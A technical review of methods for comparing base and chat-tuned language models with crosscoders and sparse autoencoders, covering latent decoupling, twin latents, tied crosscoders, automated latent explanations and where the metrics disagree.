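In the three-latent version, the chat-only latent points the same way as the shared one. However, Minder and colleagues compared the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents with all latents whose $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ was below 0.6, and found no pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They take this as further evidence that latent decoupling is less of a problem under BatchTopK, which seems right. The search included most shared latents, so it should also have found any three-latent versions. Perhaps none of the 134 chat-only latents represents an old concept in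 a new context. Or perhaps the matching shared latents score above 0.6, which is possible because the chat model's activations are larger. The crosscoder may also use one shared latent for all of a concept's contexts and reconstruct some of them badly, in which case the latent would be classed as shared and the change would be missed.

### Concepts that rarely occur in both models at once

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reached a similar idea from a different observation. In their crosscoders, the base and fine-tuned models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. Their basic toy model couldn't reproduce this, because the number of exclusive latents for each model followed the number of exclusive concepts they had put in.

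Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then changed the toy model so that all concepts came from a common pool, each with a co-activation probability. A concept with probability 1 always occurred in both models together, and one with probability 0 occurred independently in each. The crosscoder learned concepts with low probabilities as exclusive latents, in matching numbers for the two models. Both models had every concept, so an exclusive latent can represent a concept they share. The researchers call the test a crude mock-up, and they don't report how low the probability must be before a shared concept splits into exclusive latents.

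The counts for Gemma 2 2B are much less symmetric. The L1 crosscoder has 1,739 more chat-only latents than base-only ones, so at least that many chat-only latents have no base-only partner of their own. The BatchTopK crosscoder has only five base-only latents. These counts limit how many chat-only latents can come from concepts that each model represents in some contexts where the other doesn't. They don't limit how many come from concepts that only gained contexts during chat-tuning, because such a concept can appear as a shared latent plus a chat-only one.

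The developers of the tied crosscoder, a design that lets a latent fire separately in each model, produced both patterns in real models. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B to predict the last word of 2,000 texts, half ending in "blue" and half in "green". One copy learned the correct words. For the other, they swapped the two colors in half of the examples to make the two concepts more correlated. A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies learned one exclusive latent for each. Both latents promoted "blue" and "green", and their decoder vectors had a cosine of 0.97. When the developers compared the swapped copy with the original Gemma instead, they found a latent exclusive to the swapped copy but no matching latent exclusive to the original. The swapped copy's exclusive latent had a cosine of 0.91 with a shared latent.

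They suggest that fine-tuning changes the contexts in which latents fire by changing which concepts occur together. The experiment only partly supports this. A small, known change can produce near-duplicate latents, but the published result covers the latents' directions and the words they promote, not the inputs on which they fire. The developers also counted a latent as exclusive if its norm share was above 0.7 or below 0.3, which requires only a 2.3-fold difference in length.

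### Twin latents and activation divergence

Minder and colleagues looked for split concepts in their L1 crosscoder by comparing the chat vector of each chat-only latent with the base vector of each base-only latent. They found 109 pairs of twin latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They introduced activation divergence to measure how much the twins in a pair fire on different inputs.

Let $s_i(x)$ be latent $i$'s activation multiplied by the sum of its two decoder lengths. For a pair $p = (i, j)$, let $A_p$ be the highest value that either $s_i$ or $s_j$ reaches on the training text. On held-out text, define

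$$\text{high}_i = \{x : s_i(x) > 0.7A_p\}, \qquad \text{single}_i = \{x : s_i(x) > 0.7A_p \text{ and } s_j(x) < 0.3A_p\}$$

and likewise for $j$. The divergence is

$$\text{Div}_p = \frac{|\text{single}_i| + |\text{single}_j|}{|\text{high}_i \cup \text{high}_j|}$$

(In the paper's notation, only $A_p$ includes the decoder lengths. Scaling the activations too keeps the units consistent.)

Suppose $A_p$ is 10 and at least one twin exceeds 7 on 100 tokens. On 40 of them, the chat-only twin is above 7 and the base-only twin is below 3. On another 10, the reverse holds. On the remaining 50, one twin is above 7 and the other is at least 3. The divergence is therefore $(40 + 10)/100 = 0.5$. A score of 1 means that whenever one twin's activation is high, the other's is low, and a score of 0 means that this never happens.

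In about 60% of the 109 pairs, the two latents fire mainly in different contexts, and some pairs have scores close to 1. Minder and colleagues take the pairs whose latents often fire together as confirmation of latent decoupling, since one shared latent could have covered the overlap. They interpret scores close to 1 as a sign that both models encode a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

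The second conclusion needs a control. Sparse dictionaries often split one concept into several latents that have similar directions but fire in different contexts, even when trained on a single model. Some twins could therefore come from ordinary splitting that happened to put one latent in each model's class. Measuring divergence between pairs of *shared* latents with a cosine above 0.9 would show how common such splitting is.

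The encoder of a chat-only latent can read the base model's activations as well as the chat model's, so its firing pattern doesn't reflect the chat model alone. It would also help to check the activations directly, by calculating the latent scaling ratio $\nu$ only on inputs where the chat-only twin fires alone. A value near 0 would mean that the base model lacks the concept on those inputs, while a value near 1 would mean that the base model has it and the crosscoder fails to assign it to the base-only twin.

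The score also has some weaknesses of its own:

- Both twins share one maximum. If $s_j$ is always a quarter of $s_i$, the weaker twin never reaches $0.3A_p$, and the divergence is 1 even though the two fire on exactly the same inputs. Giving each twin its own maximum would fix this.
- Only high activations count. If chat-tuning adds many contexts in which a concept is weakly active, the score may not change.
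- The formula adds the two single counts, so a concept that gained contexts in the chat model can get the same score as one that lost them. Reporting the counts separately would show the direction of the change.

The 109 twin pairs also involve at most 3% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, whereas 67% of those latents failed the latent scaling test. For the failed latents without a twin, the base model's version of the concept may be spread over several latents or left in the reconstruction error, and a search for matching pairs can't detect either case.

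### The tied crosscoder

The tied crosscoder makes room for different firing contexts within one dictionary entry. Each entry has a shared part, a base part and a chat part, and each part has its own encoder, which reads both models' activations. The parts use the same pair of decoder vectors:

$$\widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j \left(f_j^{\text{shared}} + f_j^{\text{base}}\right)\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j \left(f_j^{\text{shared}} + f_j^{\text{chat}}\right)\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

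(leaving out the constant offsets). For the parenthesis concept, the shared part could fire on prose, the chat part on code and the base part on tables. The concept would stay in one entry, and comparing $f_j^{\text{shared}} + f_j^{\text{base}}$ with $f_j^{\text{shared}} + f_j^{\text{chat}}$ on any token would show which model represents the concept on that token.

An ordinary L1 penalty would again be the same whether the shared part fired alone or the other two parts fired together. The developers therefore added a factor $\eta$, set to 2, that lowers the penalty for shared firing. They trained 16,384 entries on 250 million tokens from LMSYS-Chat and the Pile, a large text collection, using layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version.

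They then counted the tokens on which each part fired and divided the base and chat counts by the shared count. If an entry has a high chat-to-shared ratio and a low base-to-shared ratio, the chat model represents its concept in contexts where the base model does not. For one refusal latent, the chat-to-shared ratio was about 0.2. If its chat and shared parts never fire on the same token and its base part hardly fires, the chat model represents the concept on about 20% more tokens than the base model does.

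But the shared part and the chat part can fire on the same token. If the shared part is at 4 and the chat part at 2, the base model gets 4 units and the chat model gets 6, so the latent fires more strongly in the chat model, but in a context where it also fires in the base model. The ratio therefore reflects both new contexts and amplification. Counting only the tokens where the chat part fires and the shared part doesn't would separate the two.

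To trace the refusal latent's origin, the developers looked at the text that most activated its chat and base parts. On LMSYS-Chat, the chat part fired most strongly on an assistant refusing requests. On the Pile, the base part fired most strongly on refusals in question-and-answer text and in replies to requests. For a second refusal latent, the base part fired on legal and medical disclaimers. They conclude that the chat model's refusals combine several kinds of refusal that the base model had already learned. They tried a similar search in a standard crosscoder, looking up the base vectors closest to each exclusive chat vector, but found nothing they could interpret.

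The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison changes both the model part and the text. Chatbot conversations contain many assistant refusals and web text contains many disclaimers, so the top examples would differ somewhat even if the latent fired identically in both models. Running both parts on the same text would avoid this problem.

In every entry whose chat part fired, the shared part fired on more tokens, so the developers found no concept that was entirely new in the chat model. They suspect that a smaller $\eta$ might reveal some, since a high $\eta$ pushes the crosscoder to merge different concepts into one entry. The firing counts therefore depend on $\eta$, which is chosen in advance, and the developers tried only one value. The shared part also has the same problem as a shared latent in the three-latent version, because one weighted sum and one threshold can't always distinguish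 a strong concept in one model from a weak concept in both. The developers hadn't yet run the tied crosscoder on the blue and green models, where the change is known.

### Reading the two encoder contributions separately

On each input, a standard crosscoder computes a separate contribution from each model to the encoder's sum. (*Delta-Crosscoder*, like Jiralerspong and Bricken, averages the two contributions instead of adding them, which changes only the scale.) One could record both contributions on every token and see where each is large, though no published base–chat study seems to do this.

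It would have the problem that Demou and colleagues found, which is that an encoder can rely on one source and ignore another that holds the same information. It would also have at least two others. First, the threshold applies to the sum of the contributions, so the base model's contribution has no natural level at which it alone counts as firing. Second, a low contribution can mean that the concept is present. For example, the chat-only latent in the three-latent version should fire on code but not on prose. Its encoder can do this by adding the concept's strength in the chat model and subtracting its strength in the base model. The chat and base contributions might then be 5 and −5 on prose, and 5 and 0 on code, so the base contribution is lower on prose, where the base model has the concept.

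The contributions would be easier to interpret if each encoder had to compute the latent activations on its own. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of this kind on three vision models. At each training step, they picked one model at random, encoded its activations with its own encoder, and used the result to reconstruct the activations of all three. Each encoder therefore gives a complete set of latent activations by itself. They could then measure how evenly each latent's firings were spread over the models, and how often it fired for the models together.

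For a base and chat model, this training would hide some differences in the contexts where a latent fires. The base encoder must also help reconstruct the chat model's activations, so training rewards it for firing wherever the chat model probably has the concept, even if the base model doesn't.

How much two models appear to agree also depends on how the dictionary picks its active latents. *SPARC* (2025), which aligns latents across models and across images and text, gives each latent a profile of concept counts for every source of activations. If $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the counts for concept $c$ in two sources, the agreement is the generalized Jaccard similarity,

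$$J(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\sum_c \min(a_c, b_c)}{\sum_c \max(a_c, b_c)}$$

which is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for profiles with nothing in common. The average was 0.80 when all sources had to use the same active latents, but 0.26 when each source chose its own. A universal sparse autoencoder scored 0.22. The high figure comes partly from forcing the sources to fire together, as a crosscoder does. The low ones show that separate encoders can disagree for reasons that have to do with training, so a low score between a base and a chat model wouldn't by itself show that chat-tuning moved the concept.

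Some recent crosscoders already have suitable encoders. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares three small language models before and after six kinds of preference tuning. Its crosscoder has an independent encoder for each model and a loss term for reconstructing one model from the other. But the paper classifies latents only by norm share and by the angle between the decoder vectors. It also trains the crosscoder on one pooled activation per prompt, taken at the final token, so comparing when latents fire could reveal differences between prompts but not between positions within a prompt.

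### The choice of text

All these measurements describe firing on a particular sample of text. Suppose chat-tuning makes a refusal latent start firing on medical questions, which make up 1 in 1,000 of the inputs on which it fires. The overall divergence or firing ratio will barely change, even if the latent now fires on every medical question. Calculating the measure separately for web text, ordinary conversations and harmful requests would reveal such a change.

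The training text also affects which latents a crosscoder learns. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder on pretraining text without chat transcripts, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%.

Another disadvantage of public conversation data is that the answers in LMSYS-Chat come from other chatbots, which Minder and colleagues note makes them unusual text for Gemma's chat model. A latent that fires when the chat model is about to refuse in its own words may behave differently on another system's refusal. For one of their tests, they therefore had the chat model write the answers. *Delta-Crosscoder* used prompts with the two models' own answers for about 20 million of its 200 million training tokens. Both choices give more weight to situations where the two models differ. This makes changes easier to find, but it also means that the measured share of changed inputs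 can't be taken as the share in ordinary use.

### Chat template tokens

The chat template, the set of special tokens that mark who is speaking, has an especially large effect on when latents fire. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, but the share of activations on these tokens varies a lot between latents. It is 97% for a latent that detects an earlier refusal by the model, and 16% and 48% for two latents that detect false statements by the user. The difference between these two latents is why the chat model seems to carry similar information both at the user's words and at the markers that follow them.

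Minder and colleagues also tested whether template tokens matter for behavior. They replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens only, then ran the result through the chat model's later layers. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as those obtained by adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 latents. Much of the difference between the models therefore lies at these few positions.

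This makes it hard to interpret a latent that fires on template tokens in the chat model alone. The base model may lack the concept, or it may represent the concept on the user's words but not on markers that it rarely or never saw in pretraining. In the tied crosscoder, for example, one entry has a shared part that fires at the end of an exchange between user and assistant. Its base part fires mostly on the line break before the next "User:", and its chat part mostly on a special end token. The two parts rarely fire on the same token, but both seem to detect that the exchange is over. A measure that checks whether a latent fires *anywhere* in a message, instead of on which token, would count this as the same context.

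Leaving the template out changes the results too. The crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues used plain speaker labels, and 1.6% of its latents are chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder from Minder and colleagues. They think the missing template and the smaller dictionary may explain some of the gap. For the Llama models, they kept the template's structure but replaced several special tokens with ordinary ones such as "####", because the base and chat models embed the special tokens very differently.

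Researchers can also keep the template in the text and exclude its tokens from the measurement. For example, when choosing latents to follow with an SAE, Sinha and colleagues skipped special tokens, the first positions of the template, and positions where the same token appears in many prompts. For firing contexts, it makes sense to calculate each measure with and without template tokens. If a shared latent's contexts differ only when template tokens are included, chat-tuning has probably changed where in the conversation the model stores the information. If the difference remains without them, the concept itself probably occurs in different content.

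## Comparing explanations of a latent in each model

Measures of firing context can show that a latent fires on different inputs in the two models, but not what those inputs have in common. If chat-tuning makes the parenthesis latent fire in computer code, someone has to read the new examples and notice that they are all code. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, researchers have a language model write a short explanation of what activates each one. In principle, comparing a latent's explanations from the base and chat models would describe in words how it changed.

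### How automated explanation works

Minder and colleagues adapted their pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). It has three steps:

1. Run the crosscoder on a large amount of text and record where the latent fires. Sort these activations into thirds (terciles), from weak to strong, and pick ten examples from each.
2. Give the thirty examples to a language model, here Llama 3.3 70B, and ask it to explain what activates the latent.
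3. Pick thirty new activating examples in the same way and mix them with text on which the latent is silent. A language model reads the explanation and predicts which texts activate the latent. Its success at this is the detection score.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that explanations written from only the strongest examples, rather than from all three terciles, are more specific but miss more of the inputs that activate the latent.

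The choice of silent text in the last step determines how hard the test is. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, uses ten random sequences and four chosen because they activate the latent. A judge that always answers "silent" would be right about ten times out of fourteen. Random text also lets vague explanations pass. For example, "computer code" would pass for a latent that fires only on Python import statements, because few random web pages contain any code.

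Minder and colleagues use harder negatives. They join all the activating examples into one string, convert it to an embedding (a vector that represents its meaning), and look for passages that have similar embeddings but don't activate the latent. For the parenthesis latent, these might be passages with dates in parentheses instead of acronyms, so an explanation that mentions only parentheses would score badly.

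They used the scores to compare the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by complete shrinkage and latent decoupling scored clearly lower. The BatchTopK latents scored about equally well throughout. Only 134 of them are chat-only, so the pipeline also seems to work for latents that write to both models.

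### One set of examples for two models

A crosscoder latent has a single activation, so the first step produces one list of examples and the second produces one explanation for both models. Running the pipeline again would only show how much explanations vary by chance.

A comparison needs examples collected separately for each model. The obvious way to collect them is to run one frozen SAE on both models. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which documents Google's SAEs for Gemma 2, reports that SAEs trained on a base model also reconstruct the activations of its chat version well. This doesn't hold for every pair of models, so reconstruction quality needs checking first.

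When the SAE is frozen, rotation can also distort the explanations. Suppose the parenthesis latent has a threshold of 0.7 and, in the base model, reads 1.0 after acronyms and 0.8 after other abbreviations. If chat-tuning rotates the concept's direction to a cosine of 0.8 with the original, the readings fall to 0.8 and 0.64, so the latent fires only after acronyms. The explanation for the chat model becomes narrower, although that model still represents the concept in both places.

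This method mostly misses changes in strength. If a latent doubles in strength on every input where it fires, each input stays in the same tercile and the explanation doesn't change. This could be a serious gap if, as *Gemma Scope* speculates, fine-tuning mainly re-weights concepts the base model already had and adds a few new ones for chat.

### Similarity between two explanations

Once each model has its own explanation, the simplest comparison is to embed both and take the cosine between the embeddings. But two explanations of an unchanged latent also differ. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much, using SAEs on two unrelated models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They explained the same latents repeatedly and changed one part of the pipeline at a time. These are the average cosines between explanations of the same latent:

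| What differed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Sample of activating examples | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Text collection | 0.84 | 0.82 |

If a latent is the same in both models, we would expect a cosine of 0.88 between its base explanation and its chat explanation. Collecting the base examples from web pages and the chat examples from conversations could lower the cosine to about 0.83 even if the latent has not changed, so both models should be run on the same text.

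A baseline for each latent is easy to add. One explains the latent several times in each model, with different samples, and compares the average similarity within models with the average similarity between them:

$$\text{change}_j = \frac{s_j^{\text{base,base}} + s_j^{\text{chat,chat}}}{2} - s_j^{\text{base,chat}}$$

If the similarities within the base and chat models are 0.90 and 0.88, and the similarity between models is 0.80, the result is 0.09. The result should be close to 0 for an unchanged latent. The typical similarity between explanations of unrelated latents would also help, because embedding models can give fairly high cosine similarities to any two short descriptions.

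Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that comparing two separate explanations doesn't explain why a model's behavior changed, and that researchers should also use placebo controls to rule out generic drift from training. Here, the placebo could be a copy of the base model trained a little longer on ordinary web text. If explanations of the latent change as much in this copy as in the chat model, the change has little to do with chat-tuning.

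High similarity between two explanations is also weak evidence that the latent stayed the same. "Fires after acronyms in parentheses in prose" and "fires after acronyms in parentheses in code" differ by only one word, so their embeddings are probably close, even though the latent would fire on completely different inputs.

### Testing one model's explanation on the other

A second method takes the explanation written for the latent in the base model and measures its detection score on the chat model's activations, which avoids comparing the wording of two explanations. If the latent fires on the same kinds of input in both models, the explanation should score about as well on the chat model as on the base model.

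The type of error shows the direction of the change. Suppose the base model's latent fires after acronyms in prose, while the chat model's fires after acronyms equally often in prose and in code. Given thirty activating and thirty silent examples from the chat model, a judge using the base explanation misses about fifteen activations, all in code. If the judge makes no other mistakes, it is right on about 45 of the 60 examples, or 75%. The misses occur in contexts that the latent gained during chat-tuning. If the latent had instead stopped firing in code, the judge would produce false alarms by wrongly predicting activations there.

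False alarms only show up if the silent examples include contexts in which the latent has stopped firing. Random text rarely contains an acronym in parentheses in code, so a test with random negatives would detect gained contexts but miss lost ones. The hard negatives from Minder and colleagues are better suited to finding lost contexts. It would be better still to add inputs on which the latent fires in the base model but not in the chat model, which can be identified directly with a frozen SAE.

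This method is itself noisy. van der Ben and colleagues found the detection score the most stable of the four scores they tested. But when they drew new activating examples, lasting differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores for Pythia and 7% for Apertus. In Pythia, the scores within one draw had a standard deviation of about 0.055. These figures imply that the difference between two scores for the same latent has a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fall from 0.65 to 0.55 in a single latent's score could therefore easily result from sampling.

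Averages are much steadier. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over five draws. With samples of this size, the method could probably detect a change in the shared latents as a group, but identifying which latents changed would take many more examples per latent.

### What published studies have done

No one seems to have published either comparison for a base model and its chat version. Chopra's May 2026 study of supervised fine-tuning uses explanations, but it starts from a model that is already chat-tuned and doesn't explain any latent again after fine-tuning.

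Chopra first found the main directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the activations. Adding each direction to the original model's activations switched some latents on or off, and Chopra flagged the directions that switched unusually many. For each flagged direction, Chopra took the ten latents that switched most often and looked up their explanations on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations of SAE latents. Chopra then used GPT-5.4-mini to sort the explanations into seven categories, including code, safety, reasoning, and "collateral" for anything unrelated to an assistant's work.

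The categories describe what activated these latents before fine-tuning. If a latent began activating in new contexts after fine-tuning, its label stayed the same. The study can therefore suggest which kinds of concept fine-tuning affected, but not how it changed them.

Its counts also depend heavily on the method. Chopra reports that training on refusals disrupted 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network. But the method takes ten latents per flagged direction, so the difference comes entirely from its flagging three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. After training on logical inference, four of the ten switched latents at layer 22 (40%) were code latents. The collateral share also varies with the SAE. After training on tool use, it was 42.5% at layer 22 with the smallest SAE and 12% with the largest.

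The ready-made labels can also be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Text written to fit this label didn't activate the latent, because the latent responds to the programming language Dart. Another latent, labelled as third-person singular verbs, actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Writing text to fit an explanation is also a useful way to compare models. One could write passages that fit the latent's explanation in the base model, run them through both models, and compare the frozen SAE's activations. Both models would process the same text, and no judge would have to predict which passages activate the latent.

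### Two refusal latents under one label

A correct explanation can still be too coarse to show a change. *SAGE* (2025) points out that explanations written in a single pass often fail on latents that respond to several distinct patterns. Rare contexts are especially easy to miss. If chat-tuning adds a context that makes up 5% of a latent's activations, a random sample of thirty examples contains one or two cases on average, which the explainer may well ignore, and about one sample in five contains none.

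A coarse label can miss differences between latents, as two latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder show. Both are chat-only, not shared latents that changed. Latent 70149 fires on requests for harmful instructions, and latent 20384 fires on stereotypes and other unethical content about race or gender. The question "How to build a bomb?" activates only the first, at 75.8, and a complaint about French people activates only the second, at 47.9.

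Their effects also differ. In the cheese experiment, latent 70149 made the chat model cite safety. When Minder and colleagues instead added latent 20384 at five times its highest observed activation, the model warned that stereotypes about the topic are harmful before discussing cheese.

If a shared latent responds to harmful instructions in the base model and to stereotypes in the chat model, a language model could reasonably describe it as "refusal" in both. The two explanations would then have perfect similarity, and comparing them would miss the change.

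The summary of interpretable latents in Minder and colleagues' paper describes both 70149 and 20384 as "Requests for harmful instructions", but the figures and the text on steering describe 20384 as a latent for stereotypes. The stereotype description appears beside a different latent, so this is probably a mix-up between rows. A reader who compared only the descriptions would conclude that 70149 and 20384 have the same trigger.

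The researchers found the real triggers by hand, reading examples from five ranges of activation strength, forming a hypothesis, and writing prompts to test it. Pairs of nearly identical prompts are especially informative. For example, latent 6583 fires when a question needs information that the model can't access, so it responds to "What is the current Gold price?" but not to "What determines the current Gold price?" Running pairs like this through both models with a frozen SAE would be a good way to check whether chat-tuning changed a shared latent's trigger, and the result wouldn't depend on how a language model words an explanation.

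### Explanations of what a latent does

Explanations built from activating text describe when a latent fires, but not its direction or its effect on output. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested an SAE whose decoder vectors had to stay close to their random starting values throughout training. The explanations of its latents still scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. Matching explanations in the base and chat models are therefore no evidence that a latent kept its direction.

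*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) introduces explanations based on output. One of its methods, VocabProj, projects a latent's vector onto the model's vocabulary and describes the latent by the tokens that stand out. For model $m$, the score of each token is an entry of

$$\mathbf{W}^{m}\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m}$$

where $\mathbf{W}^m$ is the matrix that the model uses to convert its final activation into scores for the next token.

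Output explanations suit crosscoders because each latent has two decoder vectors, which give it a separate explanation for each model. Each explanation is a list of tokens computed directly from the weights, without sampling. A latent that raises the score of a closing parenthesis in both models would have similar lists for the two.

However, the projection skips every layer between the latent and the output, so for a latent in the middle of the network it captures only the direct effect. Explaining the full effect still requires intervening on the latent while each model runs.

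*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* tests separately how well an explanation identifies a latent's triggers and how well it captures the latent's effect. Combinations of input and output explanations did best on both tests. *From Input to Output* (2026) sorts latents by how the two explanations relate. Both may express the same concept, as with a latent that fires on masonry materials and also promotes words for them. They may also express different concepts with a clear link between them, which the paper calls a shift, or have no established connection, which it calls a break.

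Applying this scheme to each model separately could reveal a change that activating text can't. For example, a latent might fire on requests for dangerous instructions in both models. It might promote words on the same topic in the base model, which is continuing the text, but the opening words of an apology in the chat model. The input explanations would be identical, but the relation between input and output would have changed from "same concept" to "shift".

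## Where the metrics disagree and what each one misses

Researchers can test the metrics by inventing a change to a latent and calculating the value each metric would give. They can't do this test with real latents, because the true changes are unknown. A few simple invented changes are enough to show which changes the metrics confuse with each other and which they miss entirely.

### Five constructed changes

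Take the parenthesis latent again, and suppose that nothing else in the activations overlaps with its direction. The latent fires at exactly 1 on every input where either model has the concept. In the base model the concept has strength 1 or is absent. The decoder vectors minimize the squared error, so each one equals that model's concept vector multiplied by the share of firing inputs on which the model has the concept. Chat-tuning then makes one of these changes:

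- Doubling: the concept is twice as strong on the same inputs.
- Rotation: the concept keeps its strength and its inputs, but its new direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the old one.
- Added contexts: the chat model has the concept on 10 inputs, and the base model has it on only 5 of them.
- Exchanged contexts: the base model has the concept on inputs 1 to 10, and the chat model has it on inputs 6 to 15.
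- New use: the activations stay the same, but later layers respond to them differently.

With added contexts, the chat decoder vector has length 1 and the base vector has length 5/10 = 0.5. With exchanged contexts, the latent fires on 15 inputs and each model has the concept on 10 of them, so both vectors have length 10/15 ≈ 0.67. The table also includes a frozen SAE from the base model, with a threshold of 0.7. All the values are calculated from the assumptions, not measured on a real model.

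| Change | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ | Decoder cosine | $\nu$ | Frozen SAE ratio $\rho$ | Context overlap | Explanations of activating text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Same |
| Rotation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | Same |
| Added contexts | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | Broader for the chat model |
| Exchanged contexts | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | Different |
| New use | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Same |

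The context overlap is the number of inputs on which both models have the concept, divided by the number on which at least one does. For the last two columns, we assume that we know these inputs, but in practice we would have to estimate them. Estimating them with a frozen SAE would give an overlap of 0 for the rotated concept, because the concept's latent doesn't activate in the chat model.

Doubling and added contexts give identical values on the first four metrics. A study that reported all four would seem to have strong evidence that chat-tuning amplified the concept, even if the concept had only spread to new inputs. With exchanged contexts, the same four metrics show no change. The frozen SAE's mean absolute change would detect the exchange, since the activation differs by 1 on 10 of the 15 inputs, but the ratio of averages does not.

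A search among shared latents would miss the doubling and the added contexts, because a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of 0.75 is outside Minder and colleagues' shared class. Of the other three changes, the decoder vectors and $\nu$ would reveal only the rotation.

Two changes to a latent can also cancel in most of the metrics. Suppose chat-tuning makes a concept twice as strong but restricts it to half of its old inputs, as might happen if a vague "this is a bad request" concept became a narrow trigger for refusals. The base vector has length 1 and the chat vector has length 2 × 0.5 = 1. The cosine, $\nu$ and $\rho$ are all 1, as they would be for an unchanged latent, and only the context overlap, at 0.5, is different.

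The crosscoder's reconstruction errors could help separate a doubling from added contexts. After a doubling, the latent reconstructs both models perfectly. With added contexts, the base reconstruction contains 0.5 units of the concept on all ten inputs, but the true amount is 1 on five of them and 0 on the rest. The squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, which is half of the concept's total squared amount of 5. With exchanged contexts, a third of the concept is unexplained in each model. None of the scores in the table uses these errors. They would be noisier in a real crosscoder, where other latents reduce some of the error and a concept's strength varies from input to input anyway.

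### An encoder that adds two signals

The table assumes that the latent fires at 1 whether one model has the concept or both do. That could happen if the encoder read only the chat model. But a standard encoder adds the two models' signals, and this alters the result for added contexts. If each model that has the concept contributes 1, the latent fires at 2 on the five common inputs and at 1 on the five new ones. The lengths of the least-squares decoder vectors are then

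$$\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\| = \frac{5 \cdot 2}{5 \cdot 4 + 5 \cdot 1} = 0.4, \qquad \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\| = \frac{5 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1}{25} = 0.6$$

so the change now looks like a 1.5-fold amplification, with a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of 0.67. Averaging the signals, as in *Delta-Crosscoder* and the work of Jiralerspong and Bricken, gives the same ratio.

A negative encoder bias lowers the ratio further. With a bias of −0.5, the activations are 1.5 and 0.5 and the ratio is 1.33. With a bias of −1, the latent no longer fires on the new inputs, so the ratio is 1 and the crosscoder needs a separate chat-only latent for those inputs, as in the three-latent example. So the same change in the models can give a ratio of 2, 1.5 or 1, depending on what the encoder learned. Exchanged contexts give a ratio of 1 either way, because the two models' signals are symmetric.

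### How closely the norm score and latent scaling agree

In their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ has a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction version $\nu^r$ and 0.87 with the error version $\nu^\varepsilon$. (These are presumably the absolute values of negative correlations, since a chat-specific latent has a high $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ but a low $\nu$.) They conclude that $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is a valid proxy for chat-specificity in this crosscoder.

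The agreement with $\nu^\varepsilon$ is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two scores are mathematically related. In a crosscoder that has fully converged on squared error alone, each decoder vector is already the best fit to whatever the other latents leave unexplained. Latent scaling then fits the chat vector to that same remainder. For any latent with a longer vector in the chat model, the formula for an isolated latent therefore holds even if other latents overlap with it:

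$$\nu_j^\varepsilon = \frac{\cos\theta_j}{r_j} = 2\,(1 - \Delta_{\text{norm}}(j))\cos\theta_j$$

If every cosine were 1, the correlation would be exactly −1. So $\nu^\varepsilon$ adds little information beyond the norms and the cosine in a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder. It is more informative for an L1 crosscoder, where the penalty pulls the decoder vectors away from the best fit. Added contexts also affect both scores in the same way, so a high correlation doesn't show that either one measures strength.

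A correlation over a wide range of latents can be much weaker within a narrow class. Suppose the correlation is 0.87 across all latents, and the shared latents have a third of the overall spread in $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ but the same scatter around the trend. The correlation among the shared latents would then be about 0.5.

The published details on 15 chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder suggest this is a real concern. Minder and colleagues list each latent's rank among the 134 chat-only latents, where rank 1 is the most chat-specific. The latent that fires after the model has refused a request ranks 122nd by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ but 7th by $\nu^r$. The latent for requests with missing information ranks 2nd by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ but 125th by $\nu^r$. Across all 15, the rank correlation between the two metrics is about −0.4. Fifteen hand-picked latents are too few to rule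 out chance, but they show no sign of the agreement found in the crosscoder as a whole. Their $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ values range only from 0.902 to 0.953.

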